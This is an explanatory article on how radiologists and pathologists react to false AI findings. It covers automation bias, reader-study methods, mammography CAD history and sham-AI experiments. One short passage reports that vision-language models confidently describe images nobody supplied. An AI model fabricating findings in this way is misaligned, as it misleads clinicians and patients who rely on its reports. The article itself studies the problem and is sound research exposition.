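# How clinicians respond when AI reports findings that are not in the image

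## False AI findings and how their effect on readers is measured

Hospitals and screening programmes use artificial intelligence (AI) to help interpret X-rays, scans and tissue slides. The software scores an image or marks a place on it, and a clinician, usually a radiologist or a pathologist, decides what to make of the result. A false AI finding is an abnormality that an AI system reports but that the reference standard shows to be absent. The reference standard is the evidence that investigators take as the truth about a case, such as a biopsy, a CT scan or years of follow-up. Experiments have produced different estimates of how often false AI findings mislead the people who read the images, partly because they define and measure being misled in different ways.

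*Educational insights of artificial intelligence assisted chest radiograph interpretation in lung cancer* (Tugwell-Allsup, England and Owen, 2025) reproduces a chest radiograph from a normal control patient. Commercial software reported fluid around the lung, consolidation (air spaces filled with fluid or pus) and partial collapse. The software scores each abnormality from 0 to 100% and reports those above 15%. A consultant radiologist who looked again found that the image was underexposed, meaning too little of the X-ray beam had passed through the patient, and that the pale lung bases resembled disease.

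A radiologist who receives this result can accept it and report an effusion, or leave the question open and ask for a repeat film or a CT. The radiologist can also notice the poor exposure, dismiss the finding and report a normal chest. The last response is correct in this case, but a radiologist who dismisses AI findings out of habit will eventually dismiss a true one.

### Three kinds of false finding

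False findings often occur because the software mistakes a harmless structure for disease. Tugwell-Allsup and colleagues traced false findings on chest radiographs to nipples, breast tissue, the shoulder blade and blood vessels seen end-on. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) collected ten brain scans on which software had marked normal anatomy as an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery that can burst. Five of the marks were on vessel loops, three on funnel-shaped widenings where a branch begins, and two on small penetrating arteries. In such cases, the reader can examine a real structure under the mark to determine what it is.

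When AI marks tissue where experts see nothing, as happens on mammograms, the reader has no other explanation for the mark to settle on. It is also harder to establish whether the mark is false. Tugwell-Allsup and colleagues show a radiograph of a 62-year-old woman that was originally reported as normal. Software run years later marked a nodule in the right upper lobe, and a CT taken five years and five months after the radiograph showed a cancer in that lobe. The study selected patients already known to have developed lung cancer, so the case is little evidence of how often such marks turn out to be correct. But it does show that a mark counted as false after two years of follow-up could be counted as true after six.

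A vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text, can describe an image that nobody supplied. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) found that the models they tested did this confidently more than 60% of the time on average. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) describes similar behaviour with blank images and unrelated scans.

In many experiments, the reference standard is expert opinion. In the study by Kim and colleagues, two senior neuroradiologists decided which of the software's marks were false, and a catheter angiogram, the more definitive test, was available for one patient out of twenty. "False" in such experiments means that good experts disagree with the software, which is a reasonable working standard but a weaker one than a biopsy.

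### Automation bias, anchoring and discounting

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice over one's own judgement or contrary evidence. *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes the formal definition from Mosier and colleagues, which covers two types of error. In an omission error, people miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. In a commission error, which a false AI finding can cause, they act on a machine's wrong directive.

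In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology professionals to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 pieces of tissue, first alone and two weeks later with an AI estimate on the screen. Direct DNA sequencing requires 25% tumour cells, so the clinically important distinction is whether an estimate is above or below that level. In 38 of the 560 readings with AI (about 7%), a participant whose first estimate was on the correct side of 25% moved to the wrong side when the AI estimate was also on the wrong side.

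Anchoring is the pull of a first-seen value or opinion on a later judgement, even when the reader adjusts away from it. Suppose a pathologist would have said 60%, sees an AI estimate of 80% and answers 70%. A count of commission errors would miss this shift, because the pathologist neither adopted the AI's figure nor crossed the 25% line. Rosbach and colleagues modelled each aided estimate as a weighted mix of the participant's own earlier estimate and the AI's, and found weights of 0.55 and 0.44 respectively. The pull was weaker, but still present, when the AI was less accurate.

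Discounting runs the other way: the reader gives AI advice less weight than its accuracy warrants. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested 227 radiologists on chest X-rays with an AI that was more accurate than 78% of them. For the 68 radiologists who read the same patients with and without the AI, they fitted this equation:

log odds of disease after seeing the AI = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × (log odds from the reader's own view)

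The odds are the probability of disease divided by the probability of no disease. A reader who used both sources perfectly would have b and d equal to 1. Such a reader would count the AI's evidence only as far as it added to their own. The estimates were 0.26 for b and 0.88 for d, so an AI result that by itself should multiply the odds of disease by ten multiplied them by about 1.8.

These radiologists gave the AI too little weight overall, but bad advice from it could still make them less accurate on particular images. They also treated the AI as an independent second opinion, although its output was based on the same X-ray, and so counted some of the evidence twice. When the AI gave a probability between 20 and 60%, they raised their own estimates on average, although correct use of the evidence would have lowered them.

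Readers discount advice when they give it less weight than it deserves, so they can move a long way towards the AI's answer and still be discounting it. The general practitioners in *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* finished closer to an algorithm's estimate than to their own first estimate, but the researchers still called this discounting because the algorithm deserved more weight. It is also not obvious that automation causes automation bias. In *Do as AI say*, physicians often failed to dismiss inaccurate advice whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a human, which looks more like ordinary deference to a second opinion.

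### Why agreement with a wrong AI proves little

A reader who agrees with a false AI finding might have made the same mistake without the AI. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) asked 223 dermatologists to rate 24 skin lesions on a scale from definitely benign to definitely malignant, then showed them an AI recommendation and let them revise their ratings. The recommendation was deliberately wrong for five lesions, sometimes calling a benign lesion malignant and sometimes the reverse.

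That makes 1,115 readings under wrong advice, and 625 of them, or 56%, ended in a wrong answer. Someone who saw only the final answers could conclude that the AI had misled dermatologists more than half the time. In 543 of the 625, however, the dermatologist had been wrong before the AI appeared. The number who went from right to wrong was 82. (Küper and colleagues also scored undecided answers near the middle of the scale as wrong, so some of the 543 never agreed with the AI at all.)

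In the aneurysm experiment, too, counting only the ratings made with the software would overstate its effect. With the software's marks on the screen, three radiology residents gave 23 of 30 ratings above "certainly absent" at the falsely marked sites. Without the marks, they had given 11 such ratings at the same sites, so only the difference of 12 can be attributed to the software.

Humans and AI often misread the same images, because a shadow that resembles a nodule can mislead both. Agarwal and colleagues found that even among patients without the disease, radiologists working alone gave higher probabilities to the images that the AI also scored higher. Researchers who don't collect unaided readings will therefore attribute these shared errors to the AI.

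### How a reader study works

A reader study is an experiment in which clinicians interpret a fixed set of cases, usually with and without AI. In the common "multi-reader multi-case" design, the same radiologists read the same patients' cases both ways, so each radiologist serves as their own comparison. *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* reports that the US Food and Drug Administration requires this design for evaluating products before they reach the market. Readers see the cases in random order and do not know which patients have the disease. The two readings of a case are often at least a month apart so that readers forget the case.

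Kim and colleagues left at least four weeks between sessions. They split their 20 scans into two sets, and in each session readers saw one set with AI and the other without, which keeps practice and fatigue from favouring either condition. Rosbach and colleagues left two weeks between sessions, and everyone worked without AI first. No group in their experiment estimated the same tissue twice without AI. People rarely give identical estimates on two occasions, so some of the 38 harmful switches would presumably have happened anyway, and the 7% is better treated as an upper estimate of what the AI caused.

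Agarwal and colleagues tested whether a gap of two weeks is long enough for radiologists to forget the AI's prediction. The radiologists moved towards the prediction when it was on the screen, but not when they had seen it only in an earlier session, which suggests that the gap was long enough.

Some studies collect readings with and without AI in one sitting. In *Diagnostic performance with sensitivity/specificity optimized computer-aided detection to detect common abnormalities*, six radiologists read each chest radiograph alone and then again with computer-aided detection (CAD), software that marks suspicious areas. Küper and colleagues used a similar design for skin lesions. This design removes day-to-day variation, but readers commit to an answer before they see the AI's output, and anchoring may bias them towards that answer. A second look can also change a reading even without AI.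 The results do not transfer directly to a clinic where the mark is on the image from the start.

Investigators nearly always enrich the case set, including far more disease than a clinic would see, because at real screening rates a reader would have to go through hundreds of normal images to see a few cancers. *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound* matched 129 malignant lesions with 129 benign ones and told readers the mix, because people who have to guess it may shift their standards. Kim and colleagues did not tell their readers the mix, and first showed them five scans on which the software was right, to build trust.

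The AI in a reader study may be real or sham. Sham AI means results that experimenters write and present as the output of an AI system. It lets them decide exactly which cases are wrong and show every reader the same errors, but it is less realistic. Sánchez (2026) argues in *Augmentation or erosion?* that a mammography experiment with 12 wrong suggestions in 40 cases shows that radiologists are susceptible but not how large the effect is in practice, because the error rate far exceeds that of systems in clinical use and the readings had no consequences. Küper and colleagues chose their wrong cases at random, regardless of difficulty, whereas a working system's errors tend to cluster on difficult images. Rosbach and colleagues used a working detector to get realistic errors. It was highly accurate on about half of their images and substantially wrong on many of the rest. Real errors are harder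 for the experimenter to control and, since they are often plausible, probably harder for the reader to catch.

### What the studies count

The simplest measure is the false-positive rate (one minus specificity), which is the share of disease-free cases that readers call positive, compared with and without AI. It describes what happens to patients, but an average across readers can hide changes in opposite directions. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the specificity of all nine readers together was 0.79 both with and without AI, while the residents' specificity fell from 0.81 to 0.66.

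The rate of switching from right to wrong isolates the harm more sharply, but it depends on the denominator. Küper and colleagues' 82 harmful switches are 1.5% of all 5,352 readings, but 14% of the 569 in which the dermatologist began right and the AI was wrong, the only readings in which a harmful switch was possible. Rosbach and colleagues' 7% is a share of all aided readings, so it should be compared with the 1.5%. Studies should also report switches under right and wrong advice separately. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of image reading in radiography, participants' accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points where the AI was correct and fell by 4.8 points where it was incorrect (9.6 among students).

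For estimates on a numerical scale, researchers use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

A pathologist who starts at 20%, sees an AI estimate of 60% and finishes at 30% has moved 10 of a possible 40 points, giving the advice a weight of 0.25. A weight of 0 means the reader ignored the advice, 1 means they adopted it fully, and a negative weight means they moved away from it. Rosbach and colleagues cite 0.5 as roughly rational for independent, well-meant advice and 0.3 as the weight people usually give it, though the right weight must depend on how good the adviser is.

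The formula is undefined when the initial estimate equals the advice, because the denominator is then zero, and it gives extreme values when the two are close. Researchers therefore often clip the extremes. Rosbach and colleagues also used a version based on absolute distances, which stays between 0 and 1 but does not record the direction of the movement. With two weeks between estimates, a pathologist who never looked at the AI's estimate but gave a slightly different number the second time would still score above zero. Their regression weight of 0.44 may also overstate the AI's influence. The AI's estimate and a second unaided estimate would both track the truth, so they would correlate to some extent without any influence. Some of the measured anchoring is likely to be ordinary inconsistency.

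All of these measures depend on which response the researchers record. Radiologists grade breast findings in standard categories called BI-RADS and then recommend a management plan. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, residents sometimes chose the correct category but still followed the wrong AI estimate when they picked the plan. This happened in 19.4% of the cases that they had categorised correctly under misleading advice, and the researchers would have missed it if they had recorded only the category.

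### Willingness to call disease, and ability to recognise it

False positives can rise because readers become more willing to call disease or because they become worse at telling disease from health. Agarwal and colleagues separate belief from action by asking radiologists for both a probability of disease and a decision about treatment or follow-up. In their model, a radiologist acts when the odds of disease exceed the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a miss. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the radiologist should act on any probability above 10%. An AI flag can raise the radiologist's estimate above this threshold. It can also lower the threshold, for instance if the radiologist fears having to explain an ignored warning, so that the decision changes even though the estimate does not.

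Greater willingness to call cases positive raises sensitivity (the share of diseased cases called positive) and lowers specificity (the share of disease-free cases called negative). A reader who loses ability catches fewer true cases at the same rate of false alarms. Researchers often track ability with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the chance that a reader rates a randomly chosen diseased case above a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.0. AUC stays the same if a reader only becomes more willing to call cases positive.

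The residents in Kim and colleagues' study seem to have become more willing to report an aneurysm when they used AI. Their sensitivity rose from 0.69 to 1.00 and their specificity fell by 15 points, though chance could explain the fall in so small a group (p = 0.20). They reported more aneurysms, both true and false, but gained more in sensitivity than they lost in specificity. The study did not test aneurysms that the software misses, so it overstates the gain. The results do not suggest that the residents became worse at recognising aneurysms.

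### What a flag is worth when disease is rare

The more common a disease is, the more a reader should trust an AI's flag for it. If 6 of 1,000 women at a screening clinic have breast cancer, an AI with a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 90% will flag 85% of the 6 women with cancer, about 5, and 10% of the 994 without it, about 99. About 5 of the 104 flags are correct, so the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of positive calls that are correct, is just under 5%.

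Now put the same AI into an enriched reader study in which half of the cases are cancers.

| Setting | Cancers per 1,000 cases | True flags | False flags | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening clinic | 6 | 5 | 99 | 5% |
| Enriched reader study | 500 | 425 | 50 | 89% |

A radiologist who accepts the same software's flags will be right nine times in ten in the study but only one time in twenty in the clinic. Deferring to the software looks sensible in the laboratory but would be a serious error in screening, where a level of scepticism that looks like discounting in the laboratory may be about right. The same effect occurs with aneurysms. Kim and colleagues assume a prevalence of 2%, a sensitivity of 91.2% and a specificity of 83.5%, which gives roughly 18 true and 162 false flags per 1,000 people. They report a PPV of 11.3%, but that is the ratio of true flags to false ones. The PPV is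 the share of all flags that are true, which is about 10%.

Readers in a screening programme dismiss most false flags, and harm comes from the few they do not dismiss. Suppose that radiologists reading alone would recall 5% of the 99 falsely flagged women, meaning call them back for further tests, and that with the flags in view they recall 10%. That is about five more needless recalls per 1,000 women screened, or 500 in a programme that screens 100,000. Sánchez reports that in the interim results of MASAI, a large Swedish randomised trial of AI in mammography screening, standard reading led to the recall of 2.0% of women and AI-supported reading to the recall of 2.2%. Compared with the standard rate of 20 per 1,000, five more recalls would be an increase of a quarter. A small reader study could easily miss this effect, because for a radiologist who reads 20 falsely flagged mammograms, going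 from 5% to 10% means recalling two women instead of one.

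## Early computer-aided detection in mammography

Radiologists in breast screening were the first to work with large numbers of false computer findings. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved computer-aided detection (CAD) for mammography in 1998. These systems came before deep learning, so their programmers chose in advance which features the software should look for, mainly masses and calcifications, the tiny specks of calcium that sometimes accompany a cancer.

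The radiologist first read the mammogram unaided, then switched on the computer's marks and looked again at the marked places. The FDA required this order, as *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* notes (some later designs show a mark only on request). The marks were meant to help radiologists find features they had overlooked, not judge features they had already seen.

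Early results were encouraging. At a breast centre in Texas, Timothy Freer and Michael Ulissey recorded a decision on each of 12,860 screening mammograms before and after looking at the marks made by computer-aided detection (CAD). CancerNetwork reported that CAD raised the number of cancers detected by 20%. The recall rate rose from 6.5% to 7.7%, and Freer and Ulissey concluded that CAD could find more early cancers "without undue effect on the recall rate".

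Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, raised its payment for computer-aided detection (CAD) in 2002. By 2008, radiologists were using CAD for 74% of screening mammograms in the Medicare population.

### How many false marks a radiologist met

Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) report in *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography* that ImageChecker, a widely used system made by R2 Technology, had a sensitivity of about 90% and placed an average of 2.06 marks per case. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, the software placed 340 marks on 120 cases, or 2.8 per case, and marked the mammograms of 73 of the 89 women without cancer.

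At that time, about 5.5 of every 1,000 screening mammograms in American community clinics came from women who were diagnosed with breast cancer within a year. At 2.06 marks per case, the software places 2,060 marks on 1,000 mammograms. Perhaps ten of these are on cancers, if the software marks five cancers in both views. The other 2,050 are false, or about 370 for every cancer present. At 2.8 marks per case, there are about 500 false marks for every cancer.

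Radiologists would have found most of the marked cancers without the software. Working alone, they missed about a fifth of cancers, or roughly one per 1,000 mammograms, so they had to review about 2,000 false marks for each cancer that a mark could help them find. A radiologist who read 2,000 mammograms a year would see about 4,100 false marks and at most two marked cancers that they had overlooked.

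A computer-aided detection mark on a place that the radiologist had already examined and judged normal was almost worthless as evidence, and radiologists seem to have given the marks little weight. According to Diagnostic Imaging, Yale researchers who followed 5,875 consecutive screening mammograms in 2005 found a poor correlation between the marks and the readings of specialist breast radiologists.

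### False marks and needless recalls

The most direct experiment on false marks used 120 cases with 340 CAD marks. Of these cases, 89 were women without cancer and 31 were women whose mammograms had been read as negative but whose cancer appeared before their next screening. Nineteen radiologists read the cases with and without CAD, and all of them recalled more women with it. Recalls of women without cancer rose from 287 to 405 out of 1,691 readings, or from 17% to 24%.

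They also identified the cancer more often, in 42.1% of readings instead of 32.2%. They seem to have become more willing to call disease without becoming better at recognising it. A standard measure of recognition is d′ (d-prime), which is 0 for a reader who is guessing and rises as the reader better separates diseased from healthy cases. The published percentages give a d′ of 0.49 without CAD and 0.51 with it. Robert Nishikawa's team in Chicago saw a similar pattern in an observer study, in which sensitivity rose 10% and recalls also rose, according to Health Imaging's *AJR* report.

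Zheng and colleagues (2001), in *Soft-copy mammographic readings with different computer-assisted detection cuing environments*, varied the accuracy of the marks. Seven radiologists read digitised mammograms without marks and under four marking schemes, which marked either 90% or 50% of the abnormalities and added an average of either 0.5 or 2 false marks per image. The radiologists performed better than they had without marks when the scheme marked 90% of abnormalities and added 0.5 false marks per image. Their performance fell as the marks became less accurate. Extra false marks impaired detection of masses most, while missing marks impaired detection of calcifications most.

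Poor marks also led the radiologists in Zheng's study to miss more abnormalities in unmarked areas. A false mark can therefore do harm if the reader believes it or if it distracts the reader from another part of the image. Counts of needless recalls don't include the harm from distraction.

Observational evidence from screening films is harder to interpret. *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions* describes a re-reading of 315 cancer cases and 861 randomly chosen normal cases with CAD. Among the normal cases, readers were more likely to recall those with marks, and larger marks were associated with more recalls. But the study compared different women, and a suspicious-looking shadow makes both a mark and a recall more likely. Some association would therefore exist even if readers had not looked at the marks.

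### Cancers without a mark

Alberdi and colleagues studied the opposite error, in which the software fails to mark a cancer. They started from a British trial in which 50 readers had read 180 cases with and without ImageChecker, and their sensitivity and specificity had not differed significantly. That trial included only about 16 cancers that the software had failed to mark correctly, so the researchers assembled 60 new cases, 30 of them cancers, deliberately choosing cancers so that the software had correctly marked only 10. Twenty readers from the trial read these cases with CAD. Their results were so poor that the researchers then had 19 other readers read the cases without it.

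| Type of case | Correct with CAD | Correct without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, correctly marked (10 cases) | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, marks only in the wrong place (11) | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, no marks (9) | 21% | 46% |
| No cancer, false marks (12) | 92% | 87% |
| No cancer, no marks (18) | 94% | 88% |

The third row shows the best-known result. When the software had left a cancer mammogram unmarked, readers with CAD recalled the woman in 21% of readings, compared with 46% for readers without it. Some of these cancers were probably invisible on the films. Alberdi and colleagues set aside six that experienced readers judged undetectable, but the gap remained, with recall rates of 33% with CAD and 54% without it.

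The fourth row shows no sign that false marks misled anyone. Readers with CAD were right about falsely marked healthy women slightly more often than readers without it, although chance could explain the difference.

Different people read with and without CAD, and the researchers could not assign them at random. Those with CAD recalled fewer women in every row of the table, including women whose cancers the software had marked correctly. Some of the gap may therefore exist because the readers with CAD were more reluctant to recall women in general. Subtracting the 9-point gap for correctly marked cancers from the 25-point gap for unmarked ones roughly corrects for this, and leaves 16 points that general reluctance does not explain. Among healthy women, the groups differed by 5 points on marked cases and 6 on unmarked ones, so the same correction suggests that false marks had almost no effect.

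Alberdi and colleagues suggest that the absence of marks reassured readers. Because the software marks most mammograms, a reader may reasonably take an unmarked one as a sign that the woman is healthy. Readers may have searched these films less thoroughly, or noticed something and dismissed it. They had learned in the earlier trial that the software marked most cancers, and many did not notice that it had become worse. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, five thought the marks were more useful in the new set because there were fewer distracting ones.

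Stephen Taplin's team studied how doctors read 341 mammograms selected from a screening population. Patient Care reported that doctors were less likely to recommend further evaluation of a visible lesion when computer-aided detection had left it unmarked than when they read without the program.

In *When and why might a computer-aided detection (CAD) system interfere with visual search?*, Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe (2012) used eye tracking to study how CAD marks change the way people search. Their 47 participants had no medical training and looked for a target in patterns of visual noise. For some participants, a simulated CAD system marked 75% of the targets and 10% of the distractors.

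In the first experiment, where the marks showed where a target might be, participants with CAD did better overall but missed unmarked targets more often than participants without it. In the second, where the marks helped to identify the target, CAD neither improved performance nor significantly worsened it. In both, participants with CAD looked at a smaller part of the image. Trained radiologists may behave differently if they have already searched the whole mammogram before seeing the marks, but this required order protects them only if they search as carefully as they would if no marks were coming.

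### What happened when clinics adopted CAD

Fenton and colleagues (2007) studied 429,345 screening mammograms from 222,135 women at 43 facilities in three US states between 1998 and 2002. Seven facilities adopted ImageChecker during that time and read 31,186 mammograms afterward. The researchers used linked cancer registries to identify which women were diagnosed within a year of screening.

| At the seven facilities | Before CAD | After CAD |
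|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% |
| Recall rate | 10.1% | 13.2% |
| Biopsies per 1,000 mammograms | 14.7 | 17.6 |
| Positive predictive value of a recall | 4.1% | 3.2% |
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 |

The first four changes were statistically significant, but the last two could easily have been due to chance, partly because only 156 women screened with CAD had cancer. Ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form confined to the milk ducts that grows more slowly than invasive cancer, made up 37% of the cancers found after adoption, compared with 28% before. The software was good at marking calcifications, which often reveal this form.

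Fenton and colleagues estimated that CAD led to 157 additional recalls and 15 additional biopsies for each extra cancer found. These numbers are consistent with the 3.6-point rise in sensitivity, but that rise may be due to chance, so the true numbers per cancer could be much higher or lower. In 2011, a second study of 1.6 million film mammograms from 684,956 women found lower specificity and no better detection with CAD, Yeager reported in *Radiology Today*.

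### Why recalls rose when radiologists dismissed nearly every mark

The seven facilities recalled 31 more women per 1,000 after they adopted CAD. If the software put about 2,050 false marks on those 1,000 mammograms, and each extra recall came from one mark, then radiologists acted on about 1.5% of the false marks and dismissed 98.5%. Freer and Ulissey's 12 extra recalls per 1,000 would mean that they dismissed about 99.4%. (Some marks fell on places that the radiologist had already decided to recall, so these are really the shares of marks that changed nothing.)

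The number of needless recalls depends on how many false marks there are as well as on how often the reader believes one:

extra recalls per 1,000 women = false marks per 1,000 women × share of marks accepted

| Share of false marks dismissed | Extra recalls per 1,000 women |
|---|---|
| 95% | 103 |
| 98.5% | 31 |
| 99% | 21 |
| 99.5% | 10 |
| 99.9% | 2 |

Even a radiologist who correctly dismisses 99 out of 100 false marks would recall about 21 more healthy women per 1,000, which is about as many as standard reading recalled in total in the Swedish MASAI trial. Training readers to be more sceptical has limited scope when they already reject 98 or 99% of the marks, and the software is useless if they also reject the few true ones. Reducing the number of false marks helps every reader at once. Flags from modern AI are more useful. *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, by Dembrower,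 Crippa and colleagues, reports that recalled women in a Swedish screening trial were more likely to have cancer if AI had flagged their mammogram than if a radiologist had.

### Whether differences between clinics explain the result

Clinics that adopt CAD may differ from those that don't. In Fenton and colleagues' study, the facilities that adopted CAD screened younger women with less dense breasts, and their radiologists had fewer years of experience. A simple comparison between users and non-users would mix the effects of these differences with the effect of the software.

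Comparing the same seven facilities before and after adoption largely avoids this problem, because their patients and radiologists changed little. A drift back towards the average is also an unlikely explanation, because these facilities had a higher specificity than the 36 that never used CAD before adoption (90.2% against 89.2%) and a lower one afterwards (87.2%). The fall in specificity became slightly larger when Fenton and colleagues left out the first three months of CAD use at each facility, so it was not limited to that early period.

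The finding that CAD made radiologists less accurate overall is weaker. The AUC was 0.871 with CAD and 0.919 without it, but this estimate comes from a statistical model of all the facilities and depends on adjusting correctly for differences between them. The sensitivity and specificity at the seven facilities that adopted CAD give a d′ of 2.15 before adoption and 2.13 after. As in the experiment with 19 radiologists, the radiologists at these facilities apparently became more willing to recall women but remained about as able to tell who had cancer.

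Other changes at the seven facilities when they installed CAD could still have contributed to the rise in recalls. Studies in which the same radiologists read the same mammograms with and without CAD don't have this weakness, and recalls rose in those too. But in Freer and Ulissey's design, the reader looks a second time only at marked areas. This makes it much easier to add a recall than to withdraw one, so the design probably overstates the net effect.

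*Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) reports a randomised British trial of 31,057 women. One reader with CAD found about as many cancers as two readers without it, and recalled 3.9% of women compared with 3.4%. Randomisation rules out differences between clinics, but the trial compared CAD with a second human reader, so it doesn't show what the first reader would have done alone. In an observational study, Matthew Gromet's group also found that single readers had higher sensitivity with CAD and only a small increase in recalls, according to AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity*.

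Lehman and colleagues (2015) provide the strongest evidence against a lasting rise in recalls. They analysed 625,625 digital mammograms that 271 radiologists at 66 US facilities read between 2003 and 2009, about four fifths of them with CAD. They found no measurable benefit from CAD and no measurable increase in false alarms. Specificity was 91.6% with CAD and 91.4% without it, and the recall rate was 8.7% with CAD and 9.1% without it. Radiologists detected 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms either way.

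Of the radiologists, 107 had read mammograms both with and without CAD, so Lehman and colleagues could compare each radiologist's results under the two conditions. Specificity was again almost the same (90.7% with CAD and 89.6% without), but sensitivity was lower with CAD (83.3% against 89.6%). They advise caution about this lower sensitivity because it comes from a subgroup and the confidence interval only just excludes no effect. The radiologists may also have used CAD on different kinds of patients from those whose mammograms they read without it.

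The software of this period still produced thousands of false marks per 1,000 women, so radiologists must have dismissed nearly all of them or recalled fewer women for other reasons. Practice may have helped radiologists dismiss false marks, although leaving out each radiologist's first year with CAD did not change the results. False marks may also have prompted some recalls while unmarked mammograms reassured radiologists about a similar number of women they would otherwise have recalled. Alberdi and colleagues' experiment suggests that such reassurance occurs, and it would also explain the lower sensitivity. Lehman and colleagues did not record individual marks, so their data cannot show which explanation is correct.

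There is good evidence that false marks can cause needless recalls, because some of it comes from experiments that differences between clinics could not have affected. The number of needless recalls they caused in routine practice is much less certain. Estimates range from about 30 per 1,000 women in the early years of CAD to none in a later study. None of the large American population studies by Fenton's and Lehman's teams found a clear gain in cancer detection. By 2015 CAD was costing the United States more than $400 million a year, and in *Rescind Medicare coverage of CAD* Fenton called on Congress to stop paying for it.

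## Sham AI results on chest radiographs, and the legal risk of overruling them

Early CAD put two or more marks on a typical mammogram, and radiologists dismissed nearly all of them. A system that gives one result per image, and is usually right, is harder to dismiss. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) tested what radiologists do when such a system is wrong, and whether they follow it more often when they believe its result will stay in the patient's file.

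### How the experiment worked

Michael Atalay, a chest radiologist, chose 90 frontal chest radiographs. Half came from patients with a single, biopsy-proven lung cancer, and half from patients whose CT scans, taken within two weeks of the radiograph, showed no nodule or mass.

Six radiologists with 1 to 14 years of experience read all 90 images in each of four sessions, which were almost four months apart on average. For each image, they decided whether to recommend a follow-up CT and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. A recommendation for CT in a patient without cancer counted as a false positive.

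The radiologists had no AI in the first session. In the other three, they saw the word "Normal" or "Abnormal" in the corner of each image, and an experimenter on a video call read it aloud. These were sham results that Atalay had assigned himself. They were right for 78 images and wrong for 12: eight normal images carried the label "Abnormal" and four cancers carried the label "Normal". The labels were the same in all three sessions, but the instructions differed:

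- **Keep:** the AI result would stay in the patient's file.
- **Delete:** the company deleted the AI result after each reading, so it would not be in the file.
- **Keep with box:** the result would stay in the file, and a thin white box would surround the suspicious region on every image that the AI called abnormal. On the eight false positives, the box surrounded crowded blood vessels or overlapping normal shadows.

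The radiologists believed they were helping to evaluate several companies' AI programs, with a different program in each session. The experimenter told them truthfully that each program had an AUC above 0.85 (the sham results scored 0.87). He also told them that he and Atalay would compare their performance with the other radiologists', but this never happened. Such a cover story is necessary because people who know that an experimenter is testing their suggestibility may resist. One radiologist partly saw through the cover story and had also missed the instructions about keeping and deleting, so the analysis covers the other five.

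### What the wrong labels did

The table gives the share of readings that were wrong. For correctly labelled images, we calculated this from the share of right answers that Bernstein and colleagues report in their supplement.

| Images | No AI | Keep | Delete | Keep with box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 normal, labelled "Abnormal" | 51.4% | 86.0% | 80.5% | 80.5% |
| 37 normal, labelled "Normal" | 22.7% | 10.3% | 9.3% | 9.3% |
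| 4 cancers, labelled "Normal" | 2.7% | 33.0% | 26.7% | 20.7% |
| 41 cancers, labelled "Abnormal" | 11.7% | 4.9% | 5.3% | 2.2% |

Five radiologists read eight falsely flagged images, so each percentage in the first row rests on 40 readings. The radiologists recommended a needless CT in about 21 of them without AI, in about 34 when the results were to be kept, and in about 32 in each of the other two conditions. (The percentages come from a statistical model, so they don't match whole numbers exactly.)

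The second row is good evidence that the labels caused the increase. In the sessions with AI, which always came after the session without it, the radiologists recommended fewer CTs for the normal images that the AI had labelled correctly. This makes it less likely that the increase came from the radiologists becoming more cautious as the study went on. The same people also read with and without AI, unlike in Alberdi and colleagues' experiment with mammograms.

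The radiologists were right in about 19 of the 40 readings without AI and about 6 with the AI results kept. The false labels therefore reduced their correct answers by roughly 70%, compared with 14% for the dermatologists in Küper and colleagues' experiment, who had committed to an answer before they saw the advice. Bernstein and colleagues' radiologists saw the label from the start, and Atalay had picked their images because an AI might plausibly get them wrong.

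### Why so many readings were wrong without AI

An unaided error rate of 51.4% is high even for a reader study. The radiologists had only a frontal view and no patient history, believed the patients were smokers aged 55 to 75, and faced no consequences for recommending a CT. But these conditions also applied to the other 37 normal images, where the error rate was 22.7%. The eight falsely flagged images were harder because Atalay had looked for normal images in which vessels or shadows could pass for disease.

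Bernstein and colleagues argue that their experiment probably understates the effect of wrong AI. They say they put the wrong labels on images the radiologists were more likely to read correctly, which should make the radiologists harder to mislead. This is true of the four mislabeled cancers, which the radiologists missed in only 2.7% of unaided readings, compared with 11.7% for the other cancers. But in unaided readings, they misread the eight mislabeled normal images more often than the other normal images.

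Some of the rise in missed cancers is also likely to come from choosing images by the results of the first session, because a group that happens to do well on an image once will usually do somewhat worse the next time, with or without AI. But if the radiologists' usual miss rate was 11.7%, as it was for the other cancers, a return to that rate would explain only part of the rise to between 20.7% and 33.0%.

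The false-positive result is best understood as a finding about doubtful images. Radiologists who were evenly divided over an image mostly recommended a CT once an AI had called it abnormal, but they might have resisted the same label on a plainly normal chest. Their confidence on the eight images barely changed, from 3.9 without AI to between 3.8 and 4.0 with it, as one would expect if the label made them more willing to act on a doubt they already had.

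### The AI still helped overall

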